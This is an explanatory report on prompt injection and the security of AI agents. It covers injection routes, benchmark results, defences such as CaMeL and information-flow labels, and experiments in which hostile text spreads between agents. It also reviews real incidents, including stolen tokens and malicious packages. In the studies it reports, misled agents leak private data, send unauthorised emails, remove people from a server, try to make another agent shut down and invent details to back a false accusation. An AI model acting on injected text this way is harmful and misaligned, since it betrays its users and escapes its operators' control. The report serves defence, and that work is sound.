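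SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. A visitor types a database command into a form on a website, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with prepared statements, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can never become a command. Language models have no separate channels for instructions and data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be.

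Separation is also hard because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. If the traveller says "do whatever the hotel asks for check-in", her agent should fill in the hotel's arrival form, but it should not send a scan of her passport to an address that somebody has added to the hotel's message. To tell the two requests apart, the agent has to judge what she meant.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish text that supplies details for an action the user has authorized from text that would expand the agent's authority. A trusted directory can supply the email address of a recipient the user has already approved. An instruction in a document to copy in another person would require new authority, which the document cannot grant. Both texts are relevant to the task, so a relevance check would allow both.

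### Why the identity and permission checks pass

Suppose text on a web page leads the traveller's agent to book an inferior room at €295. The agent signs its request with its operator's key, and its access token is current, tied to that key and valid for making bookings. The price is under €300, and the hotel logs an ordinary request from a registered agent. None of this shows whether the choice of room came from the traveller or from a stranger's web page.

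The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, except that anyone whose text it reads can try to confuse it. Narrow permissions still limit the damage if the service that acts on them receives them in full. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which it doesn't. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. But the credential it issues lets the agent send mail without those limits. If the agent then sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the message. If the service had received the restriction on recipients, it could have refused, regardless of what had misled the agent.

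In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of software risks many companies use as checklists, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. The top risk is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. The other nine are tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, people's excessive trust in agents, and rogue agents. Specialists ranked the risks by judgement, not by measuring how often each one occurs.

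### The routes in

Kai Greshake and colleagues described "indirect" prompt injection in 2023, when chatbots had only just begun to search the web. They showed that an attacker could place text where a model would later retrieve it, without contacting the user. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) surveys the routes that researchers have found since then and sorts them by where the hostile text enters.

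**Web pages and documents** remain the most exposed route, because anyone can publish a page or send an email. The text may also appear in an image or a pop-up window that an agent reads from the screen. If the agent saves what it reads to long-term memory, a single hostile document can influence tasks weeks later.

**Tool descriptions** reach the model before it chooses a tool, so a hostile description can affect an agent that never calls the tool it describes. If the traveller's agent is connected to both a currency converter and a reservation system, text in the converter's description could change how the agent uses the reservation system.

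**Tools can change after approval**, and users and companies tend to review them only once. The operator of an MCP server, or somebody who has taken it over, can later replace a tool's harmless description with a hostile one. Deng and colleagues compare the risk to that of a compromised supplier. They also cite work on sequences of tool calls that look harmless individually but do harm in combination, so reviewing each tool separately isn't enough.

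**Replies from a remote agent** let an attacker hold a conversation with the target agent, which a web page does not. While an A2A task is open, the two agents may exchange many messages before the user sees a result. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how a malicious agent could hide instructions in these messages and adapt them to the other agent's answers, a technique it called "agent session smuggling".

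Unit 42 demonstrated this attack on a financial assistant that consulted a hostile research agent. In one demonstration, the assistant disclosed its earlier conversation with the user and details of its own set-up. In another, it bought shares the user had not asked for. The researchers built both agents themselves, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often it would. The attack relied on the assistant trusting an agent it had been told to work with, and the researchers found no flaw in A2A itself. Unit 42 recommends confirming sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence, checking whether a conversation has drifted from the original task, and showing users what their agent is doing. It also recommends signed Agent Cards, though these protect only against impostors.

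### What the tests of 2026 measured

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, was the first widely used test of these attacks on agents. It has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, and 629 cases that include hostile text meant to divert the agent. Researchers still use it to compare defences, but developers have had two years to train their models against similar attacks.

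A contest can produce new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email, and the contestant controlled one piece of text the agent would read. To succeed, the contestant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final answer to the user.

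Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures count only attacks that the model's final answer did not reveal. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, for example, took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of cases, and their final answers concealed it in fewer than half of those.

Attacks also carried over between models. The 44 attacks in the collection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while attacks that had worked on one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from how developers train models to follow instructions in general, rather than from one company's mistakes.

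The contestants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually could not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound, but only for attacks that use a single piece of text. The test did not include hostile agents that adapt over a long exchange, like those in Unit 42's demonstrations.

Newer models resist attacks of this kind much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, gives results on a later Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison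 excludes models that the contestants had already attacked, because attacks made for a particular model work unusually well on it.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from a different test, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% of attempts that came through outside material. The lower figure is the relevant one for an agent reading other people's web pages.

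A model's score depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by learning from earlier results. The table shows how much one model's results can vary.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Success without injection filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Stored attacks that worked on many models | 0.1% per attempt | Not reported |
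| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an earlier Claude model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | A stronger version of Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Both results are correct for their tests, but a buyer who saw only the top row would think the problem nearly solved, while the bottom row alone would persuade a buyer to keep the agent away from code repositories. The September figures are also for a model that is already one version old, because Anthropic released a successor in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Attackers' methods have changed too. The security company PromptArmor says that the attacks in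 its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, succeed against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark's scenarios are long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades.

### How a 1% success rate adds up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

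If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, which was the rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the contest, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A defence that blocks 99% of attempts will therefore often fail against an attacker who can keep trying.

However, the formula usually overstates the risk to any one target, because some situations are much harder to exploit than others and real attempts are therefore not independent. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the contest's 37 main scenarios. In Anthropic's easier coding test, 200 independent attempts, each with a 9.26% chance of success, would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine were never broken. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards,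 attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth.

Copies of one attack also tend to succeed or fail together. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If a hostile hotel listing reaches a thousand travellers who use the same agent, there may be no victims or several hundred.

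An attacker whose text reaches a million agents and succeeds against 0.1% of them on average can expect a thousand successes, whether or not the agents fail independently. Dependence between agents affects only how unevenly those successes are spread. A success rate that looks safe to one traveller can therefore still be profitable for a criminal, although a campaign of that size would also give defenders many chances to notice it.

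### Training and filters

Developers train models to ignore injected text by using examples of it, and this training probably explains much of the difference in resistance between model families. In the contest, a model's general ability, measured by its score on difficult science questions, was only weakly related to its resistance to attack, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Special training does not guarantee resistance, however. Meta's SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist injection, was one of the open-weight models, which were generally less resistant.

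Training adds no delay and requires nothing from the user, but it can make a model so suspicious that it ignores a legitimate request in a document, such as the hotel's arrival form.

Filters are separate programs that examine what goes into or comes out of the model. Anthropic uses one kind to inspect text from tools before the model acts on it and another to block dangerous actions before they take effect, so an attack has to defeat both. In the browser test, this combination stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. In the harder coding test, the filter on incoming text cut the attacks' success rate by more than three quarters, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

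Filtering causes false alarms. One detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in AgentDojo cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

Filters can also interfere with each other. Another Anthropic filter looks for requests to help with hacking and passes suspicious ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to the older model. Every successful attack happened there, and none happened in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. A safeguard against one danger therefore sent many requests to a model that was easier to mislead. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter may have passed on the most dangerous requests. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

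### Signed tool definitions

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which researchers proposed for MCP in 2025, addresses tools that change after a user approves them. The provider signs each tool's definition, including its description, required permissions and version number. The agent's software stores the version that the user approved. If the provider changes the definition, it must sign and issue a new version, and the software asks the user for approval again.

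ETDI cannot verify that a description is honest, so a hostile provider can sign a hostile description from the start. Frequent requests for renewed approval can also cause prompt fatigue. A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that keeps its name and inputs but starts forwarding data to an outside service. They suggest that providers publish "effect contracts" listing the data a tool may send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. Ordinary software could compare that list with the user's permissions before each call. The contract would still have to be accurate, and somebody would have to update it whenever the tool changed.

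### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool a model. It arranges the system so that a fooled model can do less. For the Lisbon booking, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the traveller's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: search for rooms, extract the prices, pick a suitable room for at most €300, book it.
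2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted page, a second model reads the page and returns only that fact, for example a price. This model can't call any tools.
4. The software records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against fixed rules, such as "send passport details only to the hotel that the user is booking".

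Text on a hotel's page can still mislead the second model about the price, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives that text. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, and its models processed nearly three times as much text.

The loss is greater for tasks that an agent cannot plan before it reads the data, such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox". Somebody also has to write the rules for step 4. CaMeL doesn't check whether information is true, so a seller's false claim about stock, like the one that steered Google's models towards a more expensive product, could still affect which room the agent chooses without altering the plan.

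Restricting an answer to a fixed form does not always make it safe. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The reply contains almost no information, but a false "yes" would send the draft out of the company. The system must also check that the source has the right to approve the release.

### Keeping track of where information came from

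CaMeL's record of sources is an example of information-flow control, a much older technique in computer security. Each piece of data carries labels that say how far the system trusts it and who may see it. When software combines two pieces, *a* and *b*, the result inherits the stricter label of each kind:

trust(a + b) = the lower of trust(a) and trust(b)

readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

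If only the traveller and the hotel may see her passport number, then only they may see any message that contains it. The system blocks the agent from sending that message to a third party, even if the agent has a valid token for sending messages. If a room's price came from an untrusted page, a total calculated from it is untrusted too, and the system can require the traveller's approval before using it in a payment.

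These labels spread quickly. One untrusted page may influence everything a model writes after reading it, and a strict system would then block nearly every action. Designers therefore have to allow exceptions. "Endorsement" lets less trusted data affect a protected decision, and "declassification" lets restricted data go to a new recipient. Each exception makes the agent more useful but also gives attackers a possible way in. Fides, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, lets the model inspect untrusted data selectively, while Prudentia looks for a plan that needs fewer exceptions.

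Labels are harder to maintain between companies. A version called multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and tool data to the next agent through separate channels, so the data never reaches that agent's planner as instructions. This works if the same organisation controls both agents. The traveller's agent could ask the travel company to keep the channels separate, but it couldn't check whether the company had done so or whether the labels the company returned were accurate.

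### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 defences relied on careful prompts, training or detection. They did not include designs like CaMeL, which restrict what a misled model can do.

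Anthropic's results with the stronger version of Shade fit this pattern. Anthropic argues that the test unusually favoured the attacker, which trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. Criminals normally don't know the exact set-up of the agent they are attacking, and repeated failures may give them away. This is a fair objection to treating 56.87% as a forecast, but it is weaker for popular agents, since an attacker can sign up for the same product and practise on it in private.

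The argument for CaMeL is instead that its protection does not depend on recognising hostile text, so cleverer text should not help an attacker add a step to the plan. The guarantee covers only the actions and data flows that the rules describe, and only if the software enforces them correctly. Computer-checked proofs for LLMbda, a formal model of this kind of system, establish limits on how protected inputs can affect what an outsider sees. Those proofs hold within the model and do not show whether a needed rule is missing.

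Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do, since training alone left every model in their contest vulnerable. In August 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier went further: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If "secure" means immune to anything an attacker might write, this is still true of agents that read freely and act on what they find, though it does not apply in the same way to a narrow agent with a fixed plan.

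Companies can move towards such narrow agents by changing how their agents communicate. Deng and colleagues recommend message formats that label which parts are instructions and which are content, with software enforcing the distinction as messages arrive. In the Lisbon booking, the travel company's reply could be a form with fields for the hotel, dates, room type and total price. This would leave little room for a hidden instruction, but the hotel also could not mention other things the traveller might want to know, such as a broken lift.

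## Can a compromise spread from one agent to many?

Suppose the hotel's reply contains hidden instructions that mislead the travel company's agent. That agent also books rooms for other customers and talks to other hotels. If it passes the instructions on, or saves them where it will read them again, one hostile message could affect people who never dealt with that hotel. Researchers have produced such spread in laboratories since 2024. In one study, it continued through chains of up to ten encounters between agents. The spread depends on conditions that operators can often remove, such as an agent's ability to rewrite its own standing instructions.

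### Messages, shared files and marketplaces

Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, so a file that two agents can open counts as a link. They argue that organisations have to govern the shared medium, such as a network or a file system, as well as the agents that use it.

**Direct messages** spread a compromise only if the receiving agent acts on the text and then repeats enough of it to affect the next agent. The agent may refuse, or it may summarise the message and leave out the harmful part. If it keeps no memory between sessions, it also has to pass the text on before the session ends. A travel company that starts a new session for each customer would normally confine the hotel's hostile text to one booking.

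**Shared memory and files** can spread a compromise from a single alteration, because any agent that later opens the altered text and trusts it is exposed. Assistants that work for different employees can already be connected this way through documents, calendars and code, even if nobody meant to connect them. A2A conversations can also act as a shared store. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point out that the protocol groups messages under an identifier but gives the group no owner. Any authenticated client that obtains the identifier can therefore read the history or plant material that affects later tasks.

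**Registries and marketplaces** can spread a fault among agents that never communicate. For this to happen, many users must install the faulty item without inspecting it closely, and it must have enough permissions on their systems to do harm. Lotfi and colleagues cite an email tool that worked properly for fifteen releases, then began copying outgoing mail to an attacker and reached hundreds of organisations.

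### Hostile messages in test networks

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) arranged agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo in a line. The first agent read a document containing hostile text, and the others refined its output. For most types of attack, success meant that the last agent produced the harmful content without revealing its source. GPT-3.5 often garbled the instructions. GPT-4o carried them out more accurately once misled, so a more capable model could do more damage.

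Another experiment simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent compromised at the start. All ten agents in the smallest town were compromised after about five rounds, and all 50 in the largest after about eleven. This result depended on a weakness in the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only the three memories that its software scored highest, and the hostile text inflated its own score. Without the inflated score, the hostile text died out after three rounds.

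Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live internal platform. More than 100 agents, running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, posted in a forum, exchanged private messages and traded on behalf of people. The researchers sent one hostile message to one agent in a test group of six and did nothing more. Each agent disclosed its principal's private data, chose another agent and forwarded the message to it, until the message had reached all six. The message kept circulating for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' principals. It stopped only when the agents reached their limits on actions. Because the test group had only six agents, the test does not show how far the message would have spread among the others on the platform.

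In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs as well as commands. In their first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent a belief to spread and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers.

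Harmless causes spread among agents running nearly every model. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spread also depended on how the agents were connected. When the first agent could reach only one other, few of the rest adopted the belief, because it usually failed to get past that second agent.

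A second experiment tested longer chains, of up to ten encounters. In each encounter, two agents met for one session, after which the software erased the conversation, so only text saved in files could survive. Texts that called for a specific action, sometimes a harmful one, spread at a fairly steady rate from one encounter to the next. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them all. A model that resists harmful beliefs may therefore still comply with harmful requests.

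Beliefs often changed as agents rephrased them. One text about American dominance lost its political content and ended up as a note about the agents' dependence on Linux, but it was still spreading.

### An altered file and a poisoned package

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers test six agents over two weeks. The agents used OpenClaw, had email and lasting memory, and could run commands. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

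A researcher persuaded Ash, one of the Kimi agents, to keep a link to a set of rules that the researcher could still edit. Later edits led Ash to remove people from the server, send unauthorised emails and try to make another agent shut down. Ash also gave the link to a third agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too. Shapira and colleagues do not report that the third agent followed the rules or that the targeted agent shut down, so the case shows only that other agents were exposed to the compromise. In another test, an agent refused to broadcast hostile text to other agents, even when the researcher disguised it or hid it in an image.

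Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested the complete cycle on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. They counted a trial as a success only if hostile text entered an agent's configuration, took effect after a restart and then appeared in the agent's messages to others. Across five models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% on Kimi K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5.

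Attacks through marketplace packages succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In separate tests that followed each chain for at most five steps, packages travelled 4.8 steps on average, web pages 4.1 and direct messages 3.0. Every agent that installs a package receives an exact copy, whereas a message tends to become vaguer and less authoritative as successive agents rewrite it. Once the attack text was in an agent's configuration, it remained there after five restarts in all 90 tests.

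An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes, a separately developed agent framework, succeeding in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for packages on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans packages before installation and loads their full instructions only when an agent needs them, which slowed the attack but did not stop it.

### Ordinary errors and shared false beliefs

An error can also spread without any hostile text. If the traveller's agent writes her arrival date as 5/8, meaning 5 August, and the travel company's agent reads it as 8 May, the hotel will reserve the wrong night. The error spreads because each agent relies on the previous one's result. It usually ends with the booking, unless somebody saves the wrong date in a record that other agents use. Comparing the final booking with the traveller's original request would help, but a warning about suspicious messages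 would not.

Reid and colleagues warn that failures can cascade through connected agents faster than a person can step in. They also describe a flaw that only looks contagious, because it appears in every copy of an agent built from the same specification. If a thousand copies misread the same hotel page, nothing has passed between them, and keeping them apart would not help. Lotfi and colleagues describe agents that keep triggering one another until they exhaust a shared budget. Microsoft's circulating message had a similar effect, although its purpose was to collect private data. A loop created without malicious intent could also exhaust a budget.

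Agents can also come to share a false belief because they treat agreement as evidence. In another test on Microsoft's platform, an attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, though the accusing agent wrote 108 of them. Worryingly, some agents invented supporting details. An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. In a third test, one attacker ran three accounts that vouched for each other, and many of the agents they approached accepted this as independent confirmation.

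Shapira and colleagues found a milder version between the two Claude agents. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his chat account. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account he said was stolen, and each then treated the other's agreement as further proof. If the claim had been true, both would have wrongly rejected it.

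Agents can conform to one another without an attacker. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name for something. Whole populations settled on one name, and could develop a strong collective preference that the agents did not have individually. No name was right or wrong, so the experiment is evidence of conformity rather than shared error.

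Contact between agents can also correct mistakes. When a researcher asked the two Claude agents separately to move a file, one refused and the other complied. They later discussed the request unprompted, and the one that had complied adopted the more cautious policy.

### From test networks to real ones

Most of these experiments made it easier for a compromise to spread than it would be in an ordinary company. The agents often had little else to do, talked at length to whichever agent the researchers had connected them to, and could edit their own instructions. In the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues examined in mid-2026, often only one agent was active at a time, so hostile text could have reached few others. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with assigned tasks spread less hostile text, mainly because they focused on those tasks and didn't pass it on.

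Attackers may also have little reason to spread a compromise from one agent to another. When several coding agents share one machine, taking over any of them already gives access to that machine. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect this to change as companies use more specialised agents with different permissions. An attacker who wanted to reach an agent that approves payments might then have to compromise several others first.

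Open agent platforms are the main exception. Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active OpenClaw instances. These agents join group chats with strangers and install packages from a shared marketplace. The researchers projected how an epidemic would spread across that whole population, but they assumed every agent has the same number of contacts, and nobody has observed such an outbreak.

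Evidence from a real platform is more reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading text but no sign that any had been very successful. They also built a local imitation of the site, where the methods that had worked between pairs of agents failed. Agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the hostile text. The only version that spread moderately well, on Gemini 3 Flash, also relied on conventional malware.

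A mixture of models probably slows spread further, because text that works on one model may fail on another. However, a good result on a single agent may not carry over to a network. Microsoft contrasts Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly immune to injected instructions in a simulated marketplace, with GPT-5, which struggled on the internal platform. Both the model and the setting differ, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from the network. Models released since these experiments generally resist injected text better, so the percentages may be too high for current agents facing the same attacks.

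### What slows the spread

Several studies tested ways of separating agents, limiting what they remember or making them more suspicious.

| Measure | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see only part of the message history | Attack success about 20% lower | Lee and Tiwari |
| Labels on messages that come from other agents | Only 5% lower with labels alone; no successful attacks when combined with a second kind of marking | Lee and Tiwari |
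| Hostile text ends up in an ordinary file instead of the agent's standing instructions | Infection of the next agent in 17% of encounters instead of 55% | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| A short warning about self-spreading ideas | Almost complete immunity | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| The strictest written security rules that the researchers found in public use | Attack success down from 65% to 37% | Zhang and colleagues |
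| A block on most system commands | Harmful action stopped, but agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials, against 76% before | Zhang and colleagues |
| A sandbox for all the agent's tools | Attack success down from 65% to zero | Zhang and colleagues |

The sandbox worked best because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The agent could still be persuaded to edit its configuration, but it edited a temporary copy that the system discarded at the end of the session. Any useful changes were lost too. Blocking commands was less effective than it looked, because agents that did no harm themselves still passed the text to others.

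Few operators seem to use the stronger protection, the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub and found none with it turned on. Fifty-one set up authentication for connections to the agent, but authentication doesn't stop hostile text that arrives through a permitted channel. Published files may not be typical, and many of these were templates or backups rather than configurations of running systems.

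The two results for written warnings are hard to reconcile. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried and failed to develop new texts that would overcome their warning, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. Zhang and colleagues used different models and attacks. In their tests, the warning and the hostile text often ended up in the same configuration file, and the model tended to follow whichever gave more specific steps. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but an operator shouldn't rely on it alone.

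There is less evidence on checks between agents. Microsoft Research saw a small fraction of agents adopt security habits that limited how far attacks spread, but the two Claude agents show that a second opinion adds little when it relies on the same source as the first. If the travel company's agent doubts a message from the hotel, it should verify the message using contact details it already had, rather than ask another agent that received the same message.

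Cleaning up after an outbreak would be harder than preventing one. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that operators might have to reset most of the infected agents at once, because any that remained could infect the others again. A company could do this for its own agents, but the travel company could not reset the hotel's agent, so its own agent might pick up the same text at the next booking even after a reset.

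## What has gone wrong in real deployments, and how often?

Most publicly known failures have been more ordinary than the many ways researchers have misled agents in laboratories. A thief used stolen tokens, a website's owner left a database open, and developers installed software from strangers. A newer kind of case appeared in 2026, in which an agent did something to an outside organisation without being asked.

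In each case below, an agent or a service built for agents exposed, changed or misused something belonging to real people or organisations. This excludes crimes in which agents were the criminals' tools, such as the one Constantin (2026) describes in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, based on an account from the security company Gambit. The victims may have had no agents, so the case shows how agents can help a thief but says little about the risk of relying on agents.

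### Stolen and exposed credentials

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to possible customers. It held access tokens for those businesses' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of its investigation, reports that from 8 to 18 August 2025 an attacker used stolen copies of these tokens to export large amounts of data. The attacker then searched the data for further credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud services. The attacker also used tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to get into a very small number of Google email accounts.

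Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". We can't tell from this figure how many of them lost data, though people who repeat it often drop the word "potentially".

Salesloft later traced the theft to an intruder who had entered its code repositories months earlier and then reached Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were stored. The chat agent did not malfunction, and the attacker did not need to interact with it. DPoP would have helped only if Drift had kept its private keys out of the intruder's reach.

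Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed credentials because its developer carelessly failed to set the rules that limit what each visitor may see. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the code. On 31 January 2026, the cloud security company Wiz found that any visitor could read and change the site's whole database (*Hacking Moltbook*). The database contained 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some conversations, agents had sent each other keys to OpenAI's services, so the flaw also exposed accounts outside Moltbook.

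Wiz could edit posts as well as read them. Since other agents read those posts, an attacker could have used the same access to plant hostile text. Moltbook finished fixing the flaw just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently, so attackers may have found it too.

The 1.5 million figure also overstates the number of people affected. Only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person posing as one.

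### Bad packages

The security company Koi found what it calls the first malicious MCP server in real use. Someone had copied the code of a genuine connector for Postmark, an email service, and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. The copy, which is the email tool that Lotfi and colleagues cite, began copying users' mail to its developer with its sixteenth version, released on 17 September 2025. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry dated nine days later in OSV, a public database of software flaws, confirms which version turned malicious.

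Nobody knows how many people the package affected. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports just over 1,643 downloads in total. Automated scanners and mirror sites also download packages, so the number of victims could be far below 300. The claim that the tool reached hundreds of organisations, which Lotfi and colleagues repeat, is therefore a guess.

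A supplier can also leak data by accident. In June 2025 the software company Asana warned roughly 1,000 customers that a flaw in its new MCP server could have exposed some of their data to other customers. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks.

OpenClaw users get many of the assistant's add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Koi had audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 (12%) to be malicious. Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign that told users to install a password-stealing program by presenting it as a requirement. Without that campaign, the share would have been about 0.2%. Unit 42 cites a separate estimate of 17% from Bitdefender Labs for the platform's first weeks. It adds that a malicious skill is so dangerous because, once installed, it can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

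Some skills were carelessly written rather than malicious. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that Snyk, another security company, found 283 of 3,984 skills exposing keys or passwords to the model. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* reports that OpenClaw's developers admitted they could not review submissions fast enough. All these percentages are shares of the packages on offer, including any malicious skills that nobody installed and that therefore did no harm.

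### Hostile text and excess permission

Most laboratory research concerns hostile text, but few public incidents have been proven to result from it. One of the clearer cases involves Cline, a coding agent whose developers used a second AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a bug report could be used, through several steps, to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The developers closed that route but left a credential working. Eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used it to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers and was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. Khan concluded that the intruder had obtained the credential by the method he had described. If he was right, the incident could be counted under any of the three causes, because hostile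 text led to a stolen credential and then to a bad package.

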